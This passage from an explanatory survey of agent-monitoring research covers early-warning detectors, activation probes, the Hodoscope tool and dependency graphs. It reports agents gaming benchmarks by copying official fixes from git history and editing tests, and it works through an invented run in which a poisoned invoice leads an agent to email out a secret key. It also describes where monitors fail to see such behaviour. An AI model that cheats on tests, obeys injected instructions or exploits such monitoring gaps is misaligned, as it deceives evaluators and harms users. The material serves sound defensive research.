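Part of this lead comes from how TRACES was trained and selected. It was trained on partial runs, while AgentDoG was trained on complete ones, and Li and colleagues chose which version of the network to keep partly by its AUROC on the first 40%, 60% and 80% of each validation run. This probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since the Llama version still reached 71.0 on ATBench without the loss on partial runs. A model may also do better on the curve by being sensitive to run length, because 40% of a long run contains more steps than 40% of a short one, and an operator watching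 a live run doesn't know how long it will be.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. On ATBench, 75.9% of the Llama version's early alarms were on unsafe runs. The published percentages fit a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs, with early alarms on 41 unsafe runs and 13 safe ones. At the same rates, if only 1% of runs were unsafe, about one early alarm in 32 would be on an unsafe run.

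### What does q_t measure?

A q_t of 0.62 at step 3 estimates how likely a run that began this way is to end up labelled "unsafe". It doesn't mean that step 3 was unsafe, or that anything has gone wrong yet. Nobody labelled the step at which each run became unsafe, so the timing of an alarm can't be checked. A rising curve isn't good evidence that danger was building up either, because the third part of the loss pushes the curve upwards in every unsafe training run.

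In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent looks up business contacts, saves personal details to a customer database, uses several access tokens and then creates a checkout without the user's confirmation. TRACES raises its alarm when the agent saves the personal details, four steps before the checkout. Li and colleagues interpret this as early recognition of an emerging risk, but TRACES could equally have learned to associate customer databases with unsafe labels. In another run, which was safe, q_t is high from the first step even though the user says explicitly that the data are synthetic and for testing.

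The missed cases suggest that TRACES responds more to sensitive-looking actions than to a missing check or an accumulating cost. In one, an agent extracts an equipment identifier from a video thumbnail and uses it, without checking it, to change the settings of a heating and cooling system. The score stays low until the agent makes the change. In another, an agent follows an instruction to ignore credit limits and runs up costs through many ordinary calls, and the score never rises.

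If detectors of this type learn what "unsafe" means in one benchmark, they should do badly on another. Jiao and Anderson tested this with TACIT, a detector that classifies complete runs from an observer's hidden states. A linear version had a macro-F1 of 93.5 on ATBench when its training data included other ATBench runs, but 59.8 when it was trained only on five other benchmarks. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, and guessing would give about 50 here.) Li and colleagues found a milder loss when they trained TRACES on ATBench and applied it to ASSEBench. Recall stayed high, but the area under the prefix curve fell.

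### Do the learned patterns explain anything?

Li and colleagues examined the steps that matched each pattern most strongly and described what they had in common. For one pattern, 96.7% of these steps came from unsafe runs. In them, a tool returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on as if it had what it needed. Describing this kind of failure would help an analyst more than a score alone.

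But four of the seven patterns they describe are variations on it, in which the agent gets bad or irrelevant data back and continues. These may partly reflect how ATBench simulates its tools. The pattern closest to the invented theft is access to accounts with credentials. Among its top matches, 56.7% of runs were unsafe, barely more than in the benchmark as a whole. This pattern would do little to explain why the invented run was dangerous.

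The patterns also contribute less to the score than their place in the design suggests:

| Input to the Llama version, on ATBench | Accuracy | Area under prefix curve |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 61.5 | 57.9 |
| Raw hidden states only | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Both | 85.5 | 77.9 |

Adding the patterns to the raw states helps, as it did on ASSEBench, but most of the information comes from the raw states, which have no description. In a separate test on ASSEBench with the Qwen observer, a bank of four patterns did better than the default eight. Li and colleagues kept eight because they expected a smaller bank to merge distinct behaviours.

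### Compressing the whole run

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a similarly named system, uses the complete run, so it gives no early warning. It appends 16 learned query tokens to the end of the run and passes everything through a language model, the compressor. Because the query tokens come last, their hidden states can draw on any part of the run, however far apart the relevant steps are. These 16 hidden states form the latent state. A second model, the reader, then processes the original text followed by the latent state, and a linear layer outputs the probability that the run is unsafe.

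Training determines which parts of the run affect the 16 vectors, so they summarize the run more selectively than an average would. With Qwen3-8B, TRACE reached 91.6% accuracy on ASSEBench, compared with 80.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 83.1% for MAGE, which maintains a written memory as the run proceeds. TRACE's advantage was largest on long inputs. On the LongSafety benchmark, MAGE's safety rate fell from about 78% to 55% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%. Hong and colleagues argue that a running memory requires choosing what to keep before anyone can know what will matter.

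Their evidence that the latent state is essential is less convincing. Removing it cut accuracy on the R-Judge benchmark from 93.4% to 47.9%, about the level of guessing. Yet Jiao and Anderson's linear detector, which has no compressor, scored 95.0 on R-Judge with a smaller model. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the drop was probably so large partly because the reader relied on the input that was removed.

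TRACE would produce a verdict on the invented run only after the key had gone, and Hong and colleagues leave live monitoring to future work. They also acknowledge that people can't read the latent state, which makes its verdicts harder to audit.

### Using the agent's own states

An analyst who has access to an agent's weights can read the agent's own activations instead of those of a second model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of the version trained only on harmless examples from those of the version trained only on reward-hacking examples. The agents then played a text-based game in which they could cheat, for instance by choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished.

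| Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Average activation score | Actions that were exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely cheated, and the 10% version scored lower than the harmless one but cheated far more often. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score identifies a disposition, and that the situation determines whether the model acts on it.

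They tested this by predicting each next action. For a broad class of bad actions, including invalid ones, the activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and whether a way to cheat was available, raised it to 0.667. For explicit exploits, the activation score alone reached 0.769, and the full set of features reached 0.756. On this measure, the added features helped to predict bad actions in general but not exploits. Only 184 of the 7,322 steps were exploits, so the small difference between the two exploit scores means little.

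### Reading dependencies from hidden states

Hidden states may also help identify links between tool calls that logs leave out. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-32B while it worked as a customer-service agent. For each pair of tool calls, they asked whether the later call used a value from the earlier call's output. They labelled a pair as linked if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier output reappeared in the later call's arguments.

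A linear probe took the states at the end of both calls and predicted whether a link existed. They tested it on runs that it had not trained on, and compared it with several simpler explanations:

| Information available to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.869 |
| Text overlap, tool names and call order | 0.830 |
| Tool names and call order | 0.823 |
| Call order only | 0.792 |
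| States of an untrained copy of the model, and call order | 0.738 |
| Hidden states, with shuffled training labels (best of 500 tries) | 0.565 |

Call order alone does well because customer-service runs follow similar routines. The hidden states add modestly to it, and comparison with the untrained copy shows that the extra information comes from what the model learned. Sun and Kazakov tested for indirect links, which pass through other calls, on a benchmark where the model writes out its whole plan at once, and found that the states added nothing beyond call order.

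They then checked whether the agent's behaviour depends on this information by replacing the states at one call with states from a different run. The replacement shifted the probe's later predictions slightly but never changed the agent's next tool call. The probe therefore detects information the model represents, but there is no evidence yet that the model acts on it.

In the invented run, text matching on a full log would be enough to find the links. Hidden states would be more useful if the agent had encoded the key before sending it, because no matching text would remain. However, the study covers only values that reappear unchanged.

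## Can a map of many runs uncover misbehaviour nobody has described?

Most of the detectors covered so far learned from runs that someone had labelled as failed, unsafe or hacked, so they mainly find the kinds of problem their makers already knew about. A language-model judge doesn't need labelled runs, but it can still miss misbehaviour that its prompt doesn't describe. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Some agents worked in copies of the software that still contained later changes, including the official fix, and could find that fix with `git log`, a command that lists a project's recorded changes.

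Zhong and colleagues showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the behaviour was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it when they added a description of the exploit. The first answer is understandable, because programmers use git log constantly. This is a single example, and Zhong and colleagues don't report whether the model, given the description, would also have flagged harmless uses of the command.

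Hodoscope is a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has described. It relies on the idea that misbehaviour is rarely spread evenly across runs. One model may cheat in a way that others don't, or a model may cheat on one benchmark because only that benchmark has a loophole. Hodoscope shows a person where one group of runs differs from the others, and the person decides whether the difference is a problem.

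### From actions to a map

Hodoscope first splits every run into individual actions, each a tool call with its result, so averaging can't dilute a bad action.

A language model then summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. Zhong and colleagues prompt the model to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, and to describe failed actions as failures. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file is summarised as reading part of a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. Without this stage, actions might cluster by project instead of by purpose. The researchers tuned the prompt on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved hacking.

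An embedding model converts each summary into 3,072 numbers, and a method called t-SNE reduces these to two coordinates on a map. t-SNE is designed to keep summaries close together if their original 3,072 numbers were similar. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates actions from the smaller groups during this step so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.

The tool then estimates how densely each group's actions occupy each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every action of the group and averages the bumps. The total volume is 1 for every group, so a group of 1,000 actions is comparable with one of 20,000. For group g, the density difference at a point p is

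Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

where f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every other group h. In words, it is the group's own density minus the average density of the others. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Part of the map | Density, model A | Density, model B | Density, model C | Δ for model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
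| Reading source files | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 |
| Searching the project's history | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 − 0.02 = +0.10 |
| Editing the tests | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 − 0.08 = 0 |

Reading files is the most common of the three activities for model A, but it doesn't stand out because the other models do it just as much. Searching the history does stand out. Hodoscope's map shows areas with a positive difference in red and those with a negative one in blue, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

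### Which actions a person reads first

Reviewers who don't want to browse can follow a suggested order. The first action is the one with the highest density weight. After that, Hodoscope repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) × (distance from x_i to the nearest action already picked)

Here x_i is the position of action i on the map, and w converts the density difference into a weight. Positive differences get weights between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones get weights between 0 and 0.1.

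Suppose three actions are candidates for the second pick (again with made-up numbers). One is almost a copy of the first pick, with a weight of 0.95 and a distance of 0.2, so it scores 0.19. Another is in a different red area, with a weight of 0.5 and a distance of 2, so it scores 1.0. The third is an ordinary action far away, with a weight of 0.1 and a distance of 3, so it scores 0.3. The reviewer therefore reads the action from the second red area next, rather than the near-copy of the first pick.

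### A loophole in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software library and asks the agent to rewrite it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and saw a cluster of git commands that was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the other models. The benchmark had left the library's git history in place, so the agent could look up the original code and copy it.

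According to OpenHands, which reported the problem to Commit0's maintainers, the remedy was a "shallow clone", a copy of the project without its earlier history. The scores of five models then fell:

| Model | Before the fix | After the fix | Tasks lost, if there were 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 2 |
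| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages, which all fit a set of 16 tasks. Agents' results vary between attempts, so any one model could lose two tasks by chance, and the table includes only the models that Zhong and colleagues count as affected. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger. About 17% of its actions matched a rule for detecting lookups of old code, and its runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer look up that code.

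This is the paper's most convincing result because nobody had reported the loophole before, and closing it provided a test that didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the map.

### Two known exploits

The other two cases are rediscoveries. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The map had separate clusters for changing what the tests expect, writing special cases into the code, and adding hidden variables to get past the tests. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they had a good idea of what cheating on it looks like.

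In the last case, the SWE-bench exploit, Zhong and colleagues compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models and found a cluster of git log commands, although these made up only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions. They describe this as a blind test.

The reviewers needed less than ten minutes and inspected at most 12 actions for each of the three discoveries. But they had built the tool themselves, and they did not test it with outside reviewers.

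### How soon did the first case appear?

To measure the saving in effort, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that recognise clear misbehaviour, such as editing a test file. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first match. They repeated this ten times, each time with a random half of the actions and a new map. The table gives the average position of the first match, so lower is better:

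| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary clustering | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that match the rule* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

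Hodoscope reduces the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The results for random reading follow from the last row. If about one action in six is a match, someone reading actions at random needs to read about six to find one. The rarest misbehaviour in these tests made up 1.1% of the actions, so the results don't show how well Hodoscope would find misbehaviour a hundred times rarer.

The test on SWE-bench is also somewhat circular, because Zhong and colleagues chose to count git log and git show as misbehaviour after the map had highlighted those commands, and for that reason. Their rule counts every use of them, though some may have been innocent. In all three tests, they counted an action's position only within the group they suspected. A Commit0 reviewer who suspected no particular model, and so read the top action from each of the 15 models, could have to read up to 15 actions to reach the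 one from MiniMax-M2.5.

### What each part contributes

Comparison between groups is the central idea of the method, but removing it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the average position rose from 4 to 62, with wide variation (standard deviation 72). In the two git cases, starting with the densest areas of the suspect model's own map worked almost as well as comparing groups, perhaps because the agents used the same few commands over and over.

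Reading actions spread evenly across the map, regardless of density, did worse on average than reading them in random order in all three tests. An even spread includes more isolated, unusual actions, most of which are harmless.

The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. When Zhong and colleagues embedded the raw text instead, the first match came at position 31, about the same as with random ordering. GPT-4o-mini and an OpenAI embedding model, both from 2024, did about as well as the newer default models. With the defaults, processing the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per action.

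The ordinary clustering in the table uses HDBSCAN, a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves out scattered points. Zhong and colleagues ran it on the comparison groups and ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters. On SWE-bench it put the first match at position 87, three times later than random order, even though they had used the correct answers to choose its settings. An action can fit poorly because it belongs to a pattern found only in the suspect group or because it is a one-off oddity, and this ranking doesn't distinguish the two. Hodoscope favours regions where the suspect group is dense and the others are sparse, which excludes most one-off oddities.

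### What the map can miss

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and the choice of groups determines what it can find. If every model cheats in the same way and about equally often, the density difference is near zero, as in the "editing the tests" row of the invented example. An analyst may still expose the behaviour by comparing new models with older ones, or by comparing the same model's behaviour on two sets of tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did for ImpossibleBench. Comparing models worked on Commit0, even if several of them used the loophole, because MiniMax-M2.5 used it much more.

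Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. The theft in the invented run would be a single point among thousands. If 200 agents had read the same poisoned invoice and each had emailed out a key, those emails might form a cluster, provided the comparison group contained few like them.

The summaries could hide even that cluster. The model is instructed to remove file names, so opening .env and opening the reply template could both become "read a file to find information for an email". Sending the key and sending the filled template could also get nearly the same description. An analyst could rewrite the prompt to keep relevant details, such as whether a file holds passwords or an address is outside the company. But the analyst would then need some idea of which details will matter, and the method was meant partly to remove that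 need.

Each action's summary also includes a language model's guess at the reason for the action. If an agent edits a test and presents the change as a correction, the summary may repeat this explanation, and the map may place the action near genuine corrections. Hodoscope leaves the final judgement to a person, but a mistake in the summary can still determine whether that person sees the action.

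### Densities on a flattened map

Two coordinates can't preserve all the distances between points described by 3,072 numbers. t-SNE prioritises close neighbours, so the distance between two clusters on the map may mean very little. It also tends to spread out crowded areas and squeeze sparse ones together, which changes the densities that Hodoscope then measures.

Comparing groups at the same place removes some of this error. Suppose t-SNE stretches the "searching the history" area to four times its proper size. Model A's density there falls from 0.12 to 0.03, and the average for the others falls from 0.02 to 0.005. Model A still has the higher density, but the difference has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.025, so a less unusual activity in an unstretched area could appear more distinctive. The sign of a difference is therefore more reliable than its size, at least where the stretching affects all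 groups alike.

Zhong and colleagues reply that the density difference is a guide for human attention, not a statistical test. They add that the prominent clusters stayed prominent when they varied the width of the bumps within reason, although they judged this by eye. Their reply defends the map well as a browsing aid, since a reviewer who clicks on a misleading red area loses only a few minutes. It defends the suggested reading order less well, because that order directly uses the sizes of the differences and the distances on the map. The repeated test is better evidence for the reading order, since the standard deviation of the first match's position across ten different maps was only about 1 on both ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench.

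There is no statistical test, so a map without red areas is not evidence that the agents behaved well. Zhong and colleagues also did not measure how many red areas show only harmless differences in working style, so the number of false leads in ordinary use is unknown.

### Passing the discovery on to a judge

A reviewer who has found a new kind of cheating might then describe it to an automatic judge. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples from the ImpossibleBench map and added them, with comments, to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating.

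| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Hacks caught at 5% false positives, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% → 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% → 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% → 58% |

The examples helped the two older judges and made the best one much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong judge may rely too much on the patterns in the examples and less on its own reasoning. The basic prompt already stated that modifying tests is never acceptable, so the examples probably added little new information for the stronger judges. This may explain the apparent conflict with the git log case, where a description was all the judge needed. Zhong and colleagues tried only one set of six examples, and another set might have worked better.

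### Letting a model name the clusters

A person still has to interpret Hodoscope's clusters. Belenky and colleagues tried to automate this step while developing their small encoder for detecting reward hacks. They planned to train the encoder, cluster its embeddings with HDBSCAN and have a language model name each cluster. They would then add the names to the training labels and repeat the process, which they hoped would produce a taxonomy of hacks from the data.

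The first round produced three names: "fabricate-output-skip-implementation", "straightforward-task-completion" and "fabricate-verifier-outputs". The second added one more, and the third added none. The clusters were almost unrelated to which runs were hacks, even though their names sound like a useful start on a taxonomy. The adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the hack label was 0.054, where 1 means a perfect match and about 0 means no more agreement than chance.

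Belenky and colleagues concluded that the encoder had learned to represent the labels instead of behaviour, and that the names reflected the naming prompt more than the data. The loop could not correct this because each round trained the encoder to reproduce the previous round's clusters. They abandoned the loop and went back to three fixed labels.

Clusters that are unrelated to hacking can still reflect some other real difference between runs. But names such as "fabricate-verifier-outputs" imply cheating, and a comparison with known labels showed that this implication was unfounded. Analysts looking for misbehaviour that nobody has described have no such labels, so they need to read the original actions or find an outside test, such as the rerun of Commit0 after the fix.

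### Violations spread over several runs

Like AISI, *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue) points out that a single trace can't show what an agent does systematically. Hodoscope deals with this by pooling actions from many runs. But it treats each action as an independent point, so it can't represent several runs that are harmful only in combination.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who divide a harmful task among many user accounts so that each transcript looks innocent. A monitor that scores one transcript at a time can't detect this, however good its judgement is. For example, one account might ask which software a company's server runs, another about weaknesses in that software, and a third for help with a program that connects to the server. Each request has a legitimate use, and on Hodoscope's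 map all three could fall among thousands of similar requests from honest users.

*Meerkat* (2026) is designed for such cases. It uses hierarchical clustering to arrange runs in a tree, with small groups of very similar runs inside larger, looser ones. An agent then searches the clusters for violations spread over several runs, so it can examine related runs together without reading the whole collection. If the three accounts' runs all mention the same server, they may end up in the same branch, and an agent that reads them side by side might recognise the plan.

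The search depends on the clustering to group related runs. The three requests concern different activities, so a clustering based mainly on the type of activity would separate them. An attacker could also vary the wording on purpose. Two nearly identical runs can be independent, and two very different runs can be linked because one used a file that the other produced. To record such links, an analyst would have to merge the runs into one graph.

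The searching agent is also a language model, so it may miss the same misbehaviour as a judge. If it treats git log as routine, it could read an entire cluster of copied solutions without flagging them. With Hodoscope, a person decides what to flag, which takes more time but doesn't require the model to recognise the problem.

### When the analyst brings the question

Transluce's Docent and AISI's Inspect Scout start from a question the analyst already has. Docent turns a question in ordinary language into a precise rubric, searches the transcripts for matches and counts how often the behaviour occurs. Inspect Scout's scanners search with either a language model or a fixed text pattern. Meerkat's agent also needs some idea of what counts as a violation before it can search for one.

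Unlike Hodoscope, tools of this kind can find a behaviour that occurs only once, or one that all models share, if they search every transcript. They need no comparison group, and they can also estimate how common the behaviour is, whereas the colours on a map show only where groups differ.

The two approaches work well in sequence. On SWE-bench, the cluster that caught the reviewers' attention contained 79 git log commands. Once they knew what to look for, they found 132 actions by the same model using a simple text rule that also matched the related command git show. An analyst could turn that rule into an Inspect Scout scanner and run it on every later benchmark, where it would catch the exploit even if every model had learned it. It would also flag ordinary uses of git log, so someone would still have to check what the agent did with the code it found.

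## How is a run drawn as a graph of tool use?

A tool-use graph records which earlier steps' results each step of a run used. An analyst can't read this from the vectors and maps described so far. For the invented run, a good graph would connect the key in the last email to the file it came from, and that file to the invoice.

### Choosing nodes and edges

The choice of nodes determines what the graph can show. With one node per tool, the graph of the invented run has three nodes, for listing, reading and sending, and the email to finance and the email that carried the key share the sending node. One node per agent suits systems in which several agents pass work to each other, but here the whole run would be a single node. With one node per step, the two emails have separate nodes. Many graphs also have nodes for the files, database rows and services that the steps touched.

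A node can represent part of a step. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) divides each call's arguments and output into pieces of text and gives each piece its own node. In the invented run, the email to finance could then be linked to the amounts on the invoice, and the theft could be linked to the instruction hidden in the invoice's last lines. The disadvantage is that the graph becomes much larger.

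There are two main kinds of edge. An execution edge links a step to the one that came after it, or an agent to a step it started. These edges can be read directly from the log, which records the order of the steps (1→2→3→4→5). A dependency edge means that a step used something an earlier step produced, and the analyst usually has to work these edges out. In the invented run, an execution edge links step 3 to step 4, although step 4 used nothing from step 3. Step 5 did use something step 3 produced, so a dependency edge links those two.

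### Two older kinds of graph

Compiler researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A program lists its statements in one order, but many could run in a different order, or at the same time, without changing the result. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) proposed a graph that keeps only the necessary links between statements. In one example, a line computes A = B × C and the next computes D = A × E + 1. The second line has a data dependence on the first, because it would use the wrong value of A if it ran earlier. A control dependence links a statement to the condition that decides whether it runs, as in "if A, then B = C × D".

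The link from the invoice to the opening of .env resembles both. The invoice supplied the file name, and its hidden instruction led the agent to open the file. An injection that asked only for "the file with the passwords" would have caused step 3 without supplying the name.

Dependences are easier to trace in a program than in an agent's run, because a program names the variables each statement uses. Finding the exact set of dependences is unsolvable, as Ferrante and colleagues note, but a compiler can cautiously list every dependence that might exist. An agent's model usually receives all the earlier text with each call, so every step might depend on every step before it, and a graph that showed all these possible dependences would be useless.

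The other ancestor is *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C for describing where data came from. It has three basic types: entities, which are things such as files; activities, which use and generate entities; and agents, which bear responsibility. Reading .env is an activity that generates an entity, the returned text, and sending the email is another activity that uses that entity. A thing that changes can be represented as several entities. The standard gives the example of a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge, and a file before and after an edit could likewise be two entities.

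W3C also warns in the standard that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, an artist may mix some paint and never put it on the canvas, in which case the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the text of .env was in the prompt when the model wrote the summary for finance, but the summary may not contain anything from .env. W3C doesn't specify how to establish that one thing derives from another.

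A correct dependency edge doesn't show that a step was justified. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. The invoice supports the totals in the summary. It also influenced the email to the outside address, but it wasn't a good reason to send that email.

### How GRADE marks its edges

Zhao's GRADE puts execution edges and dependency edges on the same nodes, which are agents, decisions, tool calls and resources such as a database row or a source file. A dependency edge can mean that a step reads or writes a resource, or that it depends on an earlier step. Resource nodes also record versions, so for a failure like the booking agent's out-of-date price, the graph can show that the price changed after the agent read it.

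GRADE marks each dependency edge with one of three grades, according to how the analyst knows about it:

- Observed: the ordinary log shows the access, as when a step edits a named file.
- Declared: extra logging recorded a read or write that the ordinary log omits. If an agent runs a script, for example, the ordinary log may contain only the command, while extra logging could list the files that the script opened.
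- Inferred: nobody logged the access, and the analyst adds the edge under a stated assumption. The weakest assumption, "full history", is that each step used every earlier step.

Without the grades, a reader can't tell a guessed edge from a logged one. Zhao points out that even an "observed" edge records only shared access to a resource and doesn't prove that a step relied on it. The scheme is still a proposal, and Zhao tested each grade only as a whole layer, never in a graph that mixed grades.

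*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a way to undo the effects of bad entries in an agent's memory. The method relies on extra logging of this sort, in which the software that runs the agent records which memories and results each step used. The repair can leave contaminated steps in place if the record lacks an edge, or discard good work if it contains a false one. The method ignores edges that record only the order of steps, because coming later is not evidence of contamination.

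### The invented run as a graph

Someone who read the full logs carefully would draw five dependency edges for the invented run and five for its harmless twin:

| Edge | What passed along it in the invented run | In the twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | The invoice's file name | The invoice's file name |
| 2→3 | The name .env | The template's name |
| 2→4 | The invoice details | The invoice details |
| 2→5 | The outside address | The colleague's address |
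| 3→5 | The key | The template's text |

The longest chain, 1→2→3→5, has three edges. GRADE summarises a graph like this with four measures, each divided by the number of steps:

- Density is the number of dependency edges per step, here 5/5 = 1.
- Depth is the number of edges on the longest chain, divided by the number of steps: 3/5 = 0.6.
- Blast is the largest share of the run that depends directly on a single step. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all use the invoice from step 2, so blast is 3/5 = 0.6.
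- Audit is the largest share of the run that a single step depends on directly. Step 5 uses steps 2 and 3, so audit is 2/5 = 0.4.

If blast is high, a fault in one step can spread to much of the run. If audit is high, checking one step means reading much of the history. Both count only direct links, so step 1 counts as affecting one later step, even though all four later steps trace back to it.

Zhao calls the share of possible edges the saturation ratio, which is different from density in this sense. Five steps allow 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 edges from an earlier step to a later one, so the invented run has a saturation ratio of 0.5. Real runs are longer and much sparser. In the six collections of runs that Zhao analysed, the median ratio ranged from 0.001 to 0.018. Even at 0.018, a run of 30 steps would have only about 8 of its 435 possible edges.

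The twin has the same five edges, so all of these numbers are the same for both runs. A detector that used only the graph's shape couldn't tell the theft from the harmless errand. The two graphs differ only in their labels, such as "key" and "outside address", so a rule that flags only the theft has to use them. Someone has to supply those labels, because nothing in a log marks a string as secret.

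### Which earlier step does an edge come from?

The measures also depend on the rule for linking a step to an earlier one. Zhao used three rules because the six collections log different things. The table applies them to the invented run, treating the folder listing and the opened files as reads and the emails as writes. The result shown for the identifier rule holds if file names, addresses, invoice numbers and the key all count as identifiers, and the summary repeats the invoice number.

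| Rule | Edges | Density | Depth | Blast | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A write depends on every earlier read | 1, 2 and 3→4; 1, 2 and 3→5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| An access depends on the last access to the same file | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A step depends on the last step that produced an identifier it uses | The five real ones | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Full history | All ten | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

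GRADE counts edges from any of the first three rules as observed, but the rules produce completely different graphs of the same run. The rule about writes omits the link from the invoice to .env and adds a false one from .env to the email for finance. Zhao used this rule as an upper bound for tau-bench, whose logs don't show which database read a write relied on. The same-file rule produces no edges because this agent never opens a file twice. It suits programming agents better, since they tend to return to the same files. The full-history figures would be the same for any five-step run.

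Zhao therefore advises researchers to state the rule when they report results. The choice also matters for prediction, since Zhao's evidence that these measures help to predict failure is fragile.

### Finding links by matching text

The identifier rule works well on the invented run because a human reader picked out the identifiers. A program needs a mechanical test. Zavrak (2026), in *MCPShield*, uses a simple one to detect attacks on agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard interface. The program links an earlier call to a later one if either of these is true:

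- The first 50 characters of the earlier result appear in the later call's arguments.
- One of the first five words of the earlier result has more than four characters and appears in the later call's arguments. A "word" here is any string between spaces, so a file name counts.

The program skips results longer than 1,000 characters. It also links each call to the next and stores both kinds of edge without a direction.

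To apply this to the invented run, suppose the folder listing begins with "invoice-118.txt" and the invoice with "Invoice 118 from Harlow Paper". The agent's summary for finance mentions Harlow and contains the word "billing". The result then depends on whether .env begins with the key, which the agent copies into its email as a complete line, or with a comment such as "# Production settings for billing".

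| Link | Real? | .env starts with the key | .env starts with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, the file name | Yes | Found | Found |
| 2–3, the name .env | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| 2–4, the invoice details | Yes | Found | Found |
| 2–5, the outside address | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| 3–5, the key | Yes | Found | Missed |
| 3–4, the word "billing" | No | Not drawn | Drawn |

The rule misses both links from the poisoned invoice to the theft because it checks only the beginning of the invoice, and the hidden instruction is at the end. Even at the beginning, ".env" would be one character too short to match. The rule does find the link from the invoice to the summary, but it would miss that link if the invoice had more than 1,000 characters, or if the agent had written "our stationery supplier" instead of "Harlow".

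With the comment at the top of .env, the graph omits the link that shows the key leaving the company and includes a false link indicating that something from .env went to finance. An analyst who relied on this graph would investigate the wrong email.

Zavrak set these limits to prevent accidental matches on short words and in long outputs. The edges were only one input to a classifier that relied mostly on the text of the calls. When Zavrak raised the 50-character limit to as many as 500, the number of edges didn't change, so on those data the test on the first five words alone determined which edges were drawn.

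A better program could search the whole result and find .env and the outside address. It would also find more accidental matches, and it would still miss anything the agent reworded, translated or encoded. Even a correct exact match doesn't show that the agent took the text from the earlier result. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* acknowledges that its own edges record "lexical reuse rather than semantic causality". For example, a reused file name might appear in the earlier result, but the agent might have learned it from the user's request.

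### Keeping the evidence for each link

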